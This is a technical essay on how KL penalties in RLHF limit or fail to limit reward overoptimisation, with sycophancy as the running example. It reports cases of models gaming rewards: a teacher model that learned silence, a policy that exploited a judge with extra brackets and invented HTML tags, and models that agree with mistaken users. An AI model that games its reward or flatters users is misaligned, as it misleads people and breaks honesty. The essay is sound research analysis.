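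A distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every k > 0, the probability of exceeding t is larger than e^(−kt) once t is large enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that whenever the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. These policies still give nearly all their answers in the same proportions as the reference policy, so if true quality is light-tailed, it ends up no better than before.

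For a heavy-tailed reward, the sum Z in the exact solution is infinite no matter how large β is, so the penalised objective has no maximum and the exponential tilt doesn't exist. Limiting the reward helps because it also limits how far any answer's probability can change.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence, with an uncertain effect on quality.

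### When large errors are very rare

The penalty works much better if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that in this case, if true quality is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, the optimal policy's quality grows without limit as β shrinks.

Suppose true quality and the reward's error are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1 under the reference policy. The exponential tilt then raises the learned reward by 2/β and true quality by 1/β, at a divergence of 1/β² nats. The gain in true quality is therefore √KL, half the gain in learned reward. True quality never falls as KL grows, so errors like these can't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured.

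Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. The scores of 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed, as did the smaller model's scores for random strings. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for strings that Starling overrated. The highest-scoring string they found was only about 1.9 points above the chat model's average, and it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence while raising the average score by about 0.02 points. This is decent evidence against heavy tails in those two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and a newer reward model could behave differently.

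If reward models have light tails, something else must explain why quality falls, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality. In one of their counterexamples, the reward is exact for very good and very bad answers but noisy for ordinary ones, with errors that average zero at every level of quality. Strong selection for reward then mostly picks ordinary answers that scored too high by chance. The decline that Gao and colleagues observed requires a worse kind of dependence, where the features that earn undeserved reward also make an answer bad. Excessive length is an example, and agreeing with a mistaken user could be another.

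### A reference that imitates trusted people

The KL penalty measures how far the policy is from the SFT model, which only imitates the people who wrote its training examples. Suppose those people would never endorse the 24-hour rule, but the SFT model endorses it 5% of the time because it learned from a limited number of examples. A policy that always endorses the rule can have a KL divergence from the SFT model as low as 3 nats, but its divergence from the people is infinite. Cohen and colleagues prove that this can happen however small the divergence from the model is, and even if the model imitates people extremely well.

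Cohen and colleagues' Mixtral experiment shows how a policy can use such a gap. The model being trained played a teacher, an untrained copy of Mixtral played the student, and the reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. The teacher had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. It learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and reliably scored half a point. The first few silences used most of the budget. After that, the reference model also gave silence a high probability, so continuing added very little to the KL divergence. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the untrained teacher to the 10-nat version 85% of the time and to the 20-nat version 89% of the time.

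A 10-nat budget allows a policy to adopt behaviour that the reference shows in one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. The trained teacher therefore probably differed more from human teachers than one would expect from its budget.

They propose a more cautious reference, which would give each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model of the trusted person gives it, and would ask a human for help when those models disagree. A policy that stayed within a KL budget of this reference would, with high probability, stay within the same budget of the trusted person. Nobody knows how to compute this reference for a large model, and it would rule out sycophancy only if the trusted person were never sycophantic.

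### Other measures of distance

Another approach is to penalise large increases in probability more heavily. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses the chi-squared divergence, which is based on the average of the ratio π/π_ref over the new policy's answers. KL averages the logarithm of that ratio. An answer that has become 1,000 times more probable therefore counts as 1,000 in the chi-squared average and 6.9 in the KL average.

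The ratio matters because it determines how well the reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

average error under π ≤ √(average ratio × mean squared error under π_ref)

A reward model that is accurate on the reference policy's answers therefore stays fairly accurate on the new policy's as long as the average ratio is small. Huang and colleagues show that combining the two penalties lowers the limit on how much an answer's probability can grow. With a reward range of 1 and β = 0.1, the limit falls from 22,000-fold to about 11-fold, up to a constant factor. Their training method, χPO, changes one line of DPO.

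Laidlaw and colleagues reach the chi-squared divergence from a different assumption, that the learned reward and the true reward have a positive correlation ρ under the reference policy. With both rewards measured in standard deviations, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ)·(learned gain − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²))

where χ² is the average ratio minus 1. If ρ = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a learned gain of one standard deviation guarantees a true gain of at least half a standard deviation. In their RLHF test, however, chi-squared gave a true reward of 16.94 against 16.81 for KL, a difference smaller than the variation between KL runs.

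They also propose comparing the situations that policies lead to (their occupancy measures), instead of only the choices they make in each situation. In a simulation of insulin dosing, giving slightly less insulin at every step looked close to the reference policy but led to dangerous glucose levels. Penalising differences in occupancy improved substantially on the reference, while the usual KL penalty did not improve on it. The two comparisons are identical for a chatbot that gives a single reply, but they could differ in a long conversation, where slightly more agreement at each turn might lead to a conversation the reference policy would almost never have had.

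*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with a Rényi divergence and proves that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, a fixed limit on that divergence bounds how far the learned reward can rise. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues for correcting the reward itself and calls KL control a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage from a wrong reward without repairing it.

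### Which kind of error sycophancy is

A reference policy that agrees with mistaken users 30% of the time can be trained to agree every time with a KL divergence of 1.2 nats from where it started, about the same as the usual figure for best-of-8 sampling. Sycophancy therefore does not depend on rare answers with enormous scores.

Replacing KL with chi-squared therefore helps less than it would against rare errors. When there are only two answers and the penalty is β times the average ratio, the best new agreement rate is

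p + p(1 − p)·Δ/(2β)

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. As before, p is the old rate and Δ is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting. With Δ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a policy that starts at 0.1% agreement reaches only 0.35%, compared with 13% under KL. But a policy that starts at 30% still reaches 82.5%, compared with 98.5% under KL. The same β need not represent the same strictness in the two formulas, but chi-squared clearly restrains rare behaviour much more than common behaviour.

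Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover this case either. On a prompt with two answers, a reward that favours agreement and a true reward that favours correction have a correlation of −1. The correlation across all prompts may still be positive, because most prompts contain no mistaken belief. If it is, the theorem guarantees only that average quality improves, and answers to mistaken users can still get worse.

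The gold-reward experiments can't detect sycophancy that comes from raters preferring agreement. The labels in these experiments match the gold reward by design, and Gao and colleagues list the gap between labels and what people actually want as the main limitation of their work. A gold model trained on raters who like agreement would also score agreement highly, so the proxy and gold rewards could both rise as the policy became more sycophantic. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters would reduce sampling error but not their preference for agreement.

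Training can also increase sycophantic agreement when the reward ranks it below correction. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that training can stall near a bad answer if its reward is above the policy's current average but below the best answer's reward. Suppose the reference policy evades the question 60% of the time, agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 10% of the time, and the rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1. Under the exact KL solution, agreement rises to 38% with a stronger penalty (β = 0.5) and falls to 2% with a weaker one (β = 0.1).

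## How strictly the penalty binds in real training runs

The formulas so far assume that training computes the KL divergence exactly, measures it from one fixed reference policy and continues until the objective stops improving. A real run estimates the divergence from samples, often follows the wrong gradient, may replace the reference along the way and usually stops short of the optimum. A published β can therefore limit the policy much more or much less than the formulas suggest. Many recent runs have no KL penalty.

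### From the objective to the training step

Applying the penalty token by token doesn't change the objective, because the terms add up to β·ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] over a whole answer. PPO implementations subtract the penalty from the reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the basis of most of the reasoning recipes below, adds it to the loss, the quantity that gradient descent reduces, as Lambert describes. Both algorithms use clipping, which limits how far one update moves a token's probability. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), clipping affects the reward and penalty together in PPO, but only the reward part in GRPO.

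GRPO also rescales the reward. It samples a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. If agreement is the only thing that affects the reward, and a fraction q of the answers agree, the gap between agreeing and correcting becomes

1/√(q(1 − q))

whatever its original size. At q = 0.3 this is 2.2 points, so a reward model that favours agreement by 0.01 points pushes as hard as one that favours it by a full point. In practice, other differences between answers contribute much of the spread and dampen the effect. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, and *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which trains a model for science and mathematics problems, both leave out the division, so in their runs a small lead stays small.

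### Aiming at a target divergence

Some implementations adjust β during training to reach a chosen KL divergence. Ziegler and colleagues computed the relative error (KL − target)/target, limited it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplied β by 1 plus a tenth of the result. β could therefore change by at most 2% per update, rising when the KL was above the target and falling when it was below.

An adaptive coefficient reliably caps drift at the target, but it also lets the policy drift that far however small the reward difference is. If every prompt is like the 30% example and the target is 0.1 nats, a reward difference of 0.5 points in favour of agreement makes β settle near 0.55, and agreement rises to 51%. With a difference of only 0.05 points, β settles near 0.055 and agreement still rises to 51%.

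### Estimating the divergence from samples

Nobody can sum over every possible answer, so implementations estimate the divergence from sampled ones. Three common estimators come from a note by the researcher John Schulman. With ρ = π_ref(y)/π(y), they are

k1 = −ln ρ

k2 = ½(ln ρ)²

k3 = ρ − 1 − ln ρ

Suppose agreement has risen from 30% to 50%, a divergence of 0.087 nats. k1 is 0.51 for an agreeing answer and −0.34 for a correcting one. These values average 0.087, but each is far from it. The values of k3 are 0.11 and 0.06, which also average 0.087 because ρ has a mean of exactly 1 under the policy. k2 averages 0.094, which is slightly too high. k3 became popular because it has low noise. According to *SeRL* (2025), GRPO puts k3 in the loss, while RLOO and Reinforce++ put k1 in the reward.

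An accurate estimate of the divergence can still give the wrong gradient. A change in the model alters both the log-ratio of each answer and how often the policy gives that answer. Software that differentiates a sampled estimate picks up only the change in the log-ratio. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, work out the consequences:

- Differentiating k1 gives an average gradient of zero, because the probabilities always sum to 1. The loss contains a penalty term that adds noise and holds nothing back.
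- Differentiating k2 gives the correct gradient, although k2 itself is a biased estimate.
- Differentiating k3 gives the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), with the two policies swapped.

Putting k1 in the reward also gives the correct gradient, because the algorithm then makes answers with a high log-ratio less probable. Using k3 there instead makes the gradient incorrect by adding a term that pushes the policy away from the reference policy's answers.

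*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested these combinations by training two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems at values of β from 0.05 to 1. With k1 in the loss, some runs became unstable. With k3 in the reward, training partly or completely collapsed at every β. The other two combinations were stable, and k1 in the reward gave better models than k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage for the Qwen model was 19% on science questions outside the training domain and 6% on mathematics. For the Llama model, it was 4% on the science questions and 16% on mathematics.

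*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, says that nearly every GRPO implementation still gets this wrong, and recommends putting the penalty in the reward until libraries ship a correction. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports one correction, which multiplies k3 by the sample's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the slightly older policy that produced it. The gradient of the product then also captures the change in sampling. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), the training library verl has another correction, which reports the value of k3 but uses the gradient of k2.

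### What the swapped divergence does to agreement

Tang and Munos also give the policy that maximises reward minus β·KL(π_ref‖π):

π(y) = β·π_ref(y)/(λ − r(y))

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. For a prompt with two answers, λ comes from a quadratic equation. The table compares the resulting agreement rates with those under the intended penalty, at β = 0.1.

| Initial agreement | Reward favours | Intended penalty | Swapped penalty |
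|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | correction by 1 | 0.002% | 2.8% |
| 30% | agreement by 0.5 | 98.5% | 87% |
| 0.1% | agreement by 0.5 | 13% | 80% |

With the swapped penalty, a correct reward leaves about 1,400 times as much sycophancy as it does with the intended penalty. As β falls, the remaining sycophancy shrinks roughly in proportion to β instead of exponentially, so reducing it to 0.002% would require a β of about 0.00007. With a reward range of 1 and β = 0.1, the swapped penalty lets an answer's probability fall by at most a factor of 11, while the intended penalty allows a factor of 22,000.

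The last row of the table is more worrying. KL(π_ref‖π) is an average over the reference policy's answers, so it becomes large when the policy stops giving answers the reference often gives, but barely changes when the policy starts giving answers the reference almost never gives. Cohen and colleagues valued the KL penalty because it keeps rare bad behaviour rare, and this version does not. Training can still only reinforce a rare answer if it is sampled, which offers some protection in practice.

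These figures treat an answer as a single decision. For long answers, Tang and Munos show that the usual sum of token-level k3 losses does not match the gradient of any standard divergence between whole answers. Even if the gradient is correct at each token, a token-level loss leaves out each token's effect on later tokens. If the opening "You're right" leads to a continuation far from the reference policy's, the loss discourages the continuation but not the opening.

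### Replacing the reference after each round

Developers often train in rounds and take the latest model as the next reference. Each round multiplies another tilt onto the last, which is why k rounds at β have the same exact solution as one round at β/k if the reward stays the same:

π_k(y) ∝ π_(k−1)(y)·e^(r(y)/β) ∝ π_0(y)·e^(k·r(y)/β)

The limit on how far any answer's log-probability can move from the original therefore grows from R/β to kR/β. The table shows the 30% example over five rounds, with β = 0.5 and a reward that is 0.5 higher for agreement.

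| Round | Agreement | KL from previous round | KL from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.8% | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 76.0% | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 89.6% | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 95.9% | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 98.5% | 0.01 | 1.11 |

A developer who logs only the divergence from the current reference would see small, shrinking values and might conclude that the model had stabilized. Lambert writes in *Over Optimization* that researchers follow the KL divergence closely during training and treat a very large value as a possible sign of a bug. After a reset, that check works only if they also measure the distance from the original model.

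If developers collect new comparisons between rounds, the rewards add up, multiplying the odds of agreement by the exponential of the summed reward differences divided by β. Repeated rounds can therefore also reduce sycophancy if later raters or a repaired reward model favour correction.

This build-up does not occur with a fixed reference. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, a paper mainly about whether models report their confidence honestly, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) argue that a strong penalty toward a well-calibrated fixed reference permanently bounds the loss of calibration. With a moving reference, they say, the penalty "slows but does not prevent" the drift, though they do not fully analyze this case. Their claims match the table in the simplest case. However, a fixed reference gives a useful bound only if β is large enough.

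*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the anchor is an exponential moving average of the policy, so it trails behind. A steady push toward agreeing with users would still eventually move the anchor.

### Where the divergence falls within an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained chat models with their base models, token by token, on harmful answers to harmful requests. The models diverged much more over the first few tokens than later on, so the training had mostly changed how replies began. When they started a base model's reply with a typical refusal phrase, the model usually went on to refuse, almost as reliably as the trained model.

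Their results are about refusals, but agreement with a user often depends on the opening words too. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud, 2025) similarly found that a small model's success at arithmetic depended heavily on a few "critical tokens". Relaxing the penalty at those tokens to encourage exploration helped the model learn more efficiently. If the reward favoured agreement, the same change would make it easier for a model to learn to open with "You're right".

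Per-token averages are also hard to interpret when answers differ in length. An average of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 0.3 nats over a 300-token reply and 10 nats over a 10,000-token chain of reasoning. Cohen and colleagues' teacher learned to stay silent with a budget of 10 nats.

### The implicit penalty in DPO

DPO has no separate KL term. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, it minimises

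−ln σ(β·[ln(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − ln(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))])

Lovén and colleagues point out that the reward implied by this loss, β·ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant for each prompt, has no upper limit. To fit a single comparison with 99% confidence at β = 0.1, the policy has to raise the log-probability of the preferred answer by 46 nats relative to the rejected one. Over a few hundred tokens, this is a modest change per token. Opposing votes on the same pair would counteract this increase, but preference datasets often contain only one vote per pair.

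The DPO loss also depends only on the difference between the two answers, so the policy can shift toward answers that were never compared, as Rafailov and colleagues described. Ordinary RLHF can detect and penalise this shift because it samples from the current policy, but DPO trains only on recorded answers.

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts β for each example. This adjusts how much each comparison changes the policy, but the loss still excludes answers that were never compared. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, resetting the reference model during DPO made little difference to summary quality, changing the win rate against reference summaries by less than two percentage points across four models.

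### Which recipes keep the penalty

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used a KL coefficient of 0.001, compared with the 0.03 and 0.1 that Ziegler and colleagues used for summaries. The comparison is reasonable because both teams standardised their rewards, although GRPO standardises them separately for each prompt. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model every 400 steps. Its first reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained for 10,400 steps, or 26 stretches of that length. If each stretch had reached the exact optimum of the intended objective, the whole run would have been equivalent to one with a KL coefficient of about 0.00004. At that value, the penalty would allow almost any change that increased the reward.

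Several later recipes drop the penalty from reasoning training. *MiMo* (2025) reports that removing it improves results without making training less stable. Olmo 3's developers call the omission common practice and saw no overoptimisation without the penalty. *Learning When to Think* (2026) trains a model to decide how long to reason, and sets the penalty's weight to zero because the penalty would discourage behaviour that the starting model rarely shows. Aryabhata 2's developers dropped the penalty because they could not fit the reference model alongside the one being trained on their two GPUs.

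Other recipes keep the KL penalty. *iGRPO* (2026), also a reasoning method, applies it at each token using the k3 estimator, and *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) penalizes divergence from the initial model with a coefficient of β = 0.01. The DeepSeek-V3.2 team varied the penalty's strength by domain and found that a weak penalty or none often worked better for mathematics.

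Some KL penalties measure drift from a recent policy rather than from the original model. In experiments that train small models from scratch, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) applies a penalty with β = 0.04 toward the policy that generated the latest batch of samples. Without it, GRPO's error grew during training when reward came only at the end. This penalty steadies the updates but does not limit total drift.

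Most of these recipes reward answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. The evidence for dropping the penalty is weaker when the reward comes from another model's judgement. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports results for both kinds of reward, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on grade-school mathematics. With a rule-based check, accuracy was 72.9% without a penalty and 72.4% with one. With a small language model as the judge, accuracy was 1.9% without a penalty and 55.5% with one, even though the judge was given the correct answer. In a similar run with a smaller model, the policy learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. Rewards for conversation are usually more like the model judge than the rule-based check, so a lab that dropped the penalty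 for mathematics would have little reason to expect the same result when training on people's preferences.

### What limits drift without a penalty

A run without a KL penalty still has a limit on how far it goes, because it stops. Consider an idealised update that multiplies each answer's probability by e^(η·r) and renormalises, where η is the step size. After T updates the policy is

π_T(y) ∝ π_0(y)·e^(η·T·r(y))

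which is exactly the optimum of a penalised run with β = 1/(ηT). With η = 0.01, 500 updates correspond to β = 0.2, enough to raise agreement from 30% to 84% if the reward favours it by half a point. Ordinary gradient steps don't follow this rule precisely, and they move more slowly when an answer is rare. But the number of steps and the learning rate clearly do part of the work that people attribute to β. The self-play safety recipe, for example, combined its penalty with a learning rate of at most 0.0000005 and stopped after 200 steps.

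DeepSeek-R1's developers also limited how long the model trained on preference-based rewards. They used these rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning, because they had found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking. For a habit that comes from people's preferences, such as sycophancy, this limit probably mattered more than a KL coefficient of 0.001.

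Clipping mainly limits how fast the policy drifts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) explains that clipping keeps the ratio of the new policy to the previous one between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε = 0.2 and the answer depends on one token, agreement with users could rise from 30% to nearly 100% in seven rounds of sampling. DeepSeek-R1's first stage used ε = 10, which allows an elevenfold increase in a single round.

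Training on the policy's own samples also tends to keep it close to where it started. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning on a new task disturbed a model's existing abilities less than supervised fine-tuning did, and they attribute this to a bias toward solutions with a small KL divergence from the starting model. Asynchronous training weakens this effect because its samples come from an older version of the policy. Shah and colleagues found that some asynchronous runs became unstable without a KL penalty but were stable with a correctly placed one at β = 0.005. The bias toward nearby solutions favours honesty only if honest answers earn the reward, since if agreement earns it, the nearest solution is a model that always agrees in the way the original sometimes did.

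## How strongly raters and reward models favour agreement

In RLHF, the reward difference Δ between agreeing and correcting comes from people's choices between answers. Several groups have examined those choices, before any policy learns from them, and found a preference for agreement that is small on average and varies widely between datasets. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that researchers often attribute sycophancy to raters' preferences but rarely test that explanation against earlier stages of training.

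### Which features predict a rater's choice

Sharma and colleagues made the first systematic study. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which crowd workers chose the better of two answers. For each pair, they asked GPT-4 which answer was more truthful, which was more polite, which agreed better with the user's beliefs, and so on through 23 features. A logistic regression then predicted the rater's choice:

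P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ αᵢ·φᵢ)

φᵢ is 1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more and 0 if they tie, and αᵢ is the feature's weight in the regression. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward written as a weighted sum of readable features. The fitted formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs not used for fitting, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter preference model (another name for a reward model) trained on the same data.

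No single feature changed an answer's probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so an answer with even the strongest feature would win only about 56% of otherwise equal comparisons. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest features, even when the researchers left out a sixth of the data at a time or excluded one of the other features. An authoritative tone sometimes had a larger effect. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win.

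The regression doesn't show that raters like sycophancy, because its agreement feature also includes agreeing with users who are right and matching a user's tastes. For example, it includes giving a vegetarian recipe to someone who mentions being vegetarian, which a model should do.

### Persuasive falsehoods against corrections

To test agreement with users who are wrong, Sharma and colleagues sorted their 266 misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability Claude 2 gave to each being true. The belief that you must wait 24 hours to report a missing person fell in the third-easiest group. They then compared a bare correction (such as "I don't think that's right"), a correction with an explanation, and a sycophantic answer. The sycophantic answers were unusually persuasive because a model instructed to deceive wrote 4,096 versions for each misconception, and the researchers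 kept the one that a preference model scored highest.

Claude 2's preference model scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. The sycophantic answer was a full paragraph and the correction a single unhelpful sentence, so the result may reflect a preference for detail as much as for agreement. The model usually scored corrections with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Human raters, five per pair, also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

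The 45% figure applies to falsehoods selected to be persuasive, and ordinary sycophantic answers might win less often. The hardest group also contains claims a reasonable person could defend, such as "we are in the midst of a sleep loss epidemic", and the researchers acknowledge that some of the misconceptions they used may be true.

### Separating warranted agreement from sycophancy

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) audited three preference datasets in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. In HH-RLHF, crowd workers picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people vote on answers to their own prompts. For Community Alignment, which was designed to capture differences in values, annotators in five countries chose among four answers. Three of the audit's researchers also helped create Community Alignment.

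A language model graded 41,783 instances. It classified each of the user's claims as valid, invalid, contested or something else, and rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In the table, the gap is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable. The last row instead compares how often only the preferred answer agreed when it shouldn't have with how often only the other answer did.

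| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unwarranted agreement | +2.3 | +2.0 | +0.1 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. HH-RLHF fits that description fairly well, but Chatbot Arena does not, since one of its largest gaps is on moral claims that the grader judged invalid. Community Alignment's raters in the United States also favoured agreement with invalid factual claims, with a gap of +10.1 points, though this comes from only 375 comparisons.

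The overall gaps look small partly because the two answers were equally agreeable in so many comparisons. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%. When the two answers differed in agreeableness, raters preferred the more agreeable one 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

By the same calculation, when exactly one of two answers agreed with something it should have challenged, raters chose that answer 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and about 50% in Community Alignment. These percentages matter more for training than the gaps in the table, because a Bradley-Terry reward depends on which answer raters choose when the answers differ.

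Raters disliked the opposite mistake more. When exactly one answer strongly challenged a valid claim, Chatbot Arena voters rejected that answer 74% of the time. This preference is sensible, but a reward model could learn from it that contradicting users is generally bad.

The audit's results depend heavily on its grader. Two other language models also found positive overall gaps in all three datasets, but any two of the three graders matched on only 54% to 61% of pairs when judging which answer was more agreeable or whether the answers tied. Random grading mistakes would pull the measured gaps toward zero, so the true gaps would be larger. Agreeable answers may also differ from challenging ones in length or quality, which could bias the gaps in either direction. The audit doesn't hold such features constant, unlike the regression by Sharma and colleagues.

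### Agreement in personal advice

Requests for personal advice often have no correct answer to compare a response with. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore bases its benchmark, ELEPHANT, on the sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of face, the self-image a person tries to maintain in an interaction. A response can protect the user's face by reassuring them, hedging its advice, or accepting their framing of the problem.

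Researchers compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for advice in three preference datasets. The preferred answers were significantly more reassuring and more indirect, but no more likely to accept the user's framing. In a later, slightly larger sample, 38% of preferred answers were reassuring, compared with 33% of rejected ones. They also added 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, where 47% of preferred answers were indirect, compared with 41% of rejected ones. Again, preferred and rejected answers did not differ significantly in how often they accepted the user's framing.

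This is mildly reassuring about replies that accept a false premise, such as the 24-hour rule. But the comparison doesn't separate true premises from false ones, so it could miss a preference for accepting false ones.

### Why raters might favour agreement

Politeness is the most obvious explanation for raters' preference for agreement, but probably only a partial one. Correcting someone can embarrass them, and a rater may find an answer that corrects the user rude. The results on advice support this explanation for tone. However, the regression by Sharma and colleagues included politeness, empathy and friendliness as separate features, and matching the user's beliefs still predicted raters' choices. That evidence depends on GPT-4 having judged those features well. Raters also don't reward every kind of social warmth. *HumT DumT* (2025) reports that the preferred answers in preference datasets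 generally sound less human than the rejected ones, with greetings as an exception.

A rater may also share the user's misconception, or may doubt it but have no way to check. In the misconception experiment, raters chose the correction less reliably on harder items, which supports these two explanations together. The experiment can't separate them because the researchers told raters not to look anything up, and measured difficulty by Claude 2's beliefs instead of the raters' own. Asking raters beforehand what they believed, and letting half of them search for the facts, would show how much each explanation contributes. The difference matters because time and a search engine would help a rater who is unsure, but one who is confidently wrong might never think to use them.

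People may also favour agreement more when the opinion is their own. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to themselves, whereas the raters in the misconception experiment judged answers to somebody else, which the researchers expected to make them more reliable. The voters' gap of +23.4 points on invalid moral claims is consistent with people disliking being told that they behaved badly. The gap also depended on what the user seemed to want. For valid claims in Chatbot Arena, it was +21.8 points when the user seemed closed to disagreement and +13.4 when the user invited it. For invalid claims from users who invited disagreement, it was −3.5, so these voters slightly preferred to be challenged.

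*Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) has related evidence from more than 7,500 conversations that users rated themselves. People who wrote more toxic prompts rated toxic replies higher. Those who thought AI should reflect their own values rated answers with reasoning and nuance lower. However, these correlations come from comparing different people. None of these studies had the writer of a prompt and a stranger rate the same pair of answers, which would be the direct test.

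### Unstable choices

Some raters may hardly have a preference. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between pairs of answers from HH-RLHF and then explain their choices. In four of each person's 20 trials, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected and described it as their choice. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and many praised the answer they had rejected. Their original choices matched the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time.

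Wu also trained reward models on HH-RLHF after reversing some of its labels. Reversing 10% lowered a small model's accuracy by only 0.9 points, so a developer watching accuracy would probably not notice. Reversing about 16% halved the average reward gap between preferred and rejected answers for that model, and a larger model needed 33%.

Instability of this kind does not by itself bias labels towards agreement. If 60% of raters prefer agreement and a random fifth of the labels are flipped, the majority shrinks to 56% and the reward difference falls from 0.41 to 0.24 points. A majority for correction would shrink in the same way. Random errors can weaken a preference but can't reverse it unless they flip more than half of the labels.

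Label errors do more harm when they cluster on difficult pairs. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels on which a reward model saw the least difference between answers, the reward signal became almost useless. Reversing the 30% with the clearest differences left it largely intact. A well-written falsehood paired with a careful correction could easily be a difficult pair, though Wu did not test sycophantic answers separately.

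### What raters are asked to judge

The differences between the three datasets suggest that instructions affect what raters prefer. A Chatbot Arena voter can pick whichever answer they like, while a Community Alignment annotator works on a task about values and may think harder about what a good answer should do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues favour this explanation, and Wu cites earlier research in which simple changes in wording or display shifted raters' preferences.

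The datasets also differ in ways unrelated to instructions. About 92% of the HH-RLHF examples contain a factual claim, compared with 59% in Community Alignment. Claims about the user's character or abilities appear in 37% of Community Alignment examples and 10% of Chatbot Arena's. Language is a less likely explanation, since the gap in the English part of Community Alignment was only +0.7 points. To isolate the effect of instructions, researchers would need to give different groups of raters the same answers with different instructions, such as "choose the answer you like" and "check the user's claim first".

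Instructions can also change a reward model's scores. Sharma and colleagues made Claude 2's preference model select more truthful answers by adding a request for truthfulness to the start of the conversation.

### How a small preference grows

A reward model can easily learn a preference that is too weak to notice in individual labels. If raters choose unwarranted agreement 55% of the time, the result after 1,000 comparisons is about three standard errors from an even split. Preference datasets often contain tens or hundreds of thousands of comparisons.

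Optimisation then magnifies this preference. Suppose a reward model reproduces exactly how often raters chose unwarranted agreement in each dataset, and a developer uses its scores without rescaling at β = 0.1. By the odds rule, a policy that starts out agreeing with mistaken users 30% of the time would come to agree with them 91% of the time under HH-RLHF's preferences, 78% under Chatbot Arena's and 33% under Community Alignment's. These figures are only illustrative, because they attribute the whole preference to agreement and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any models on these labels. But they show why a gap of two percentage points could be harmful.

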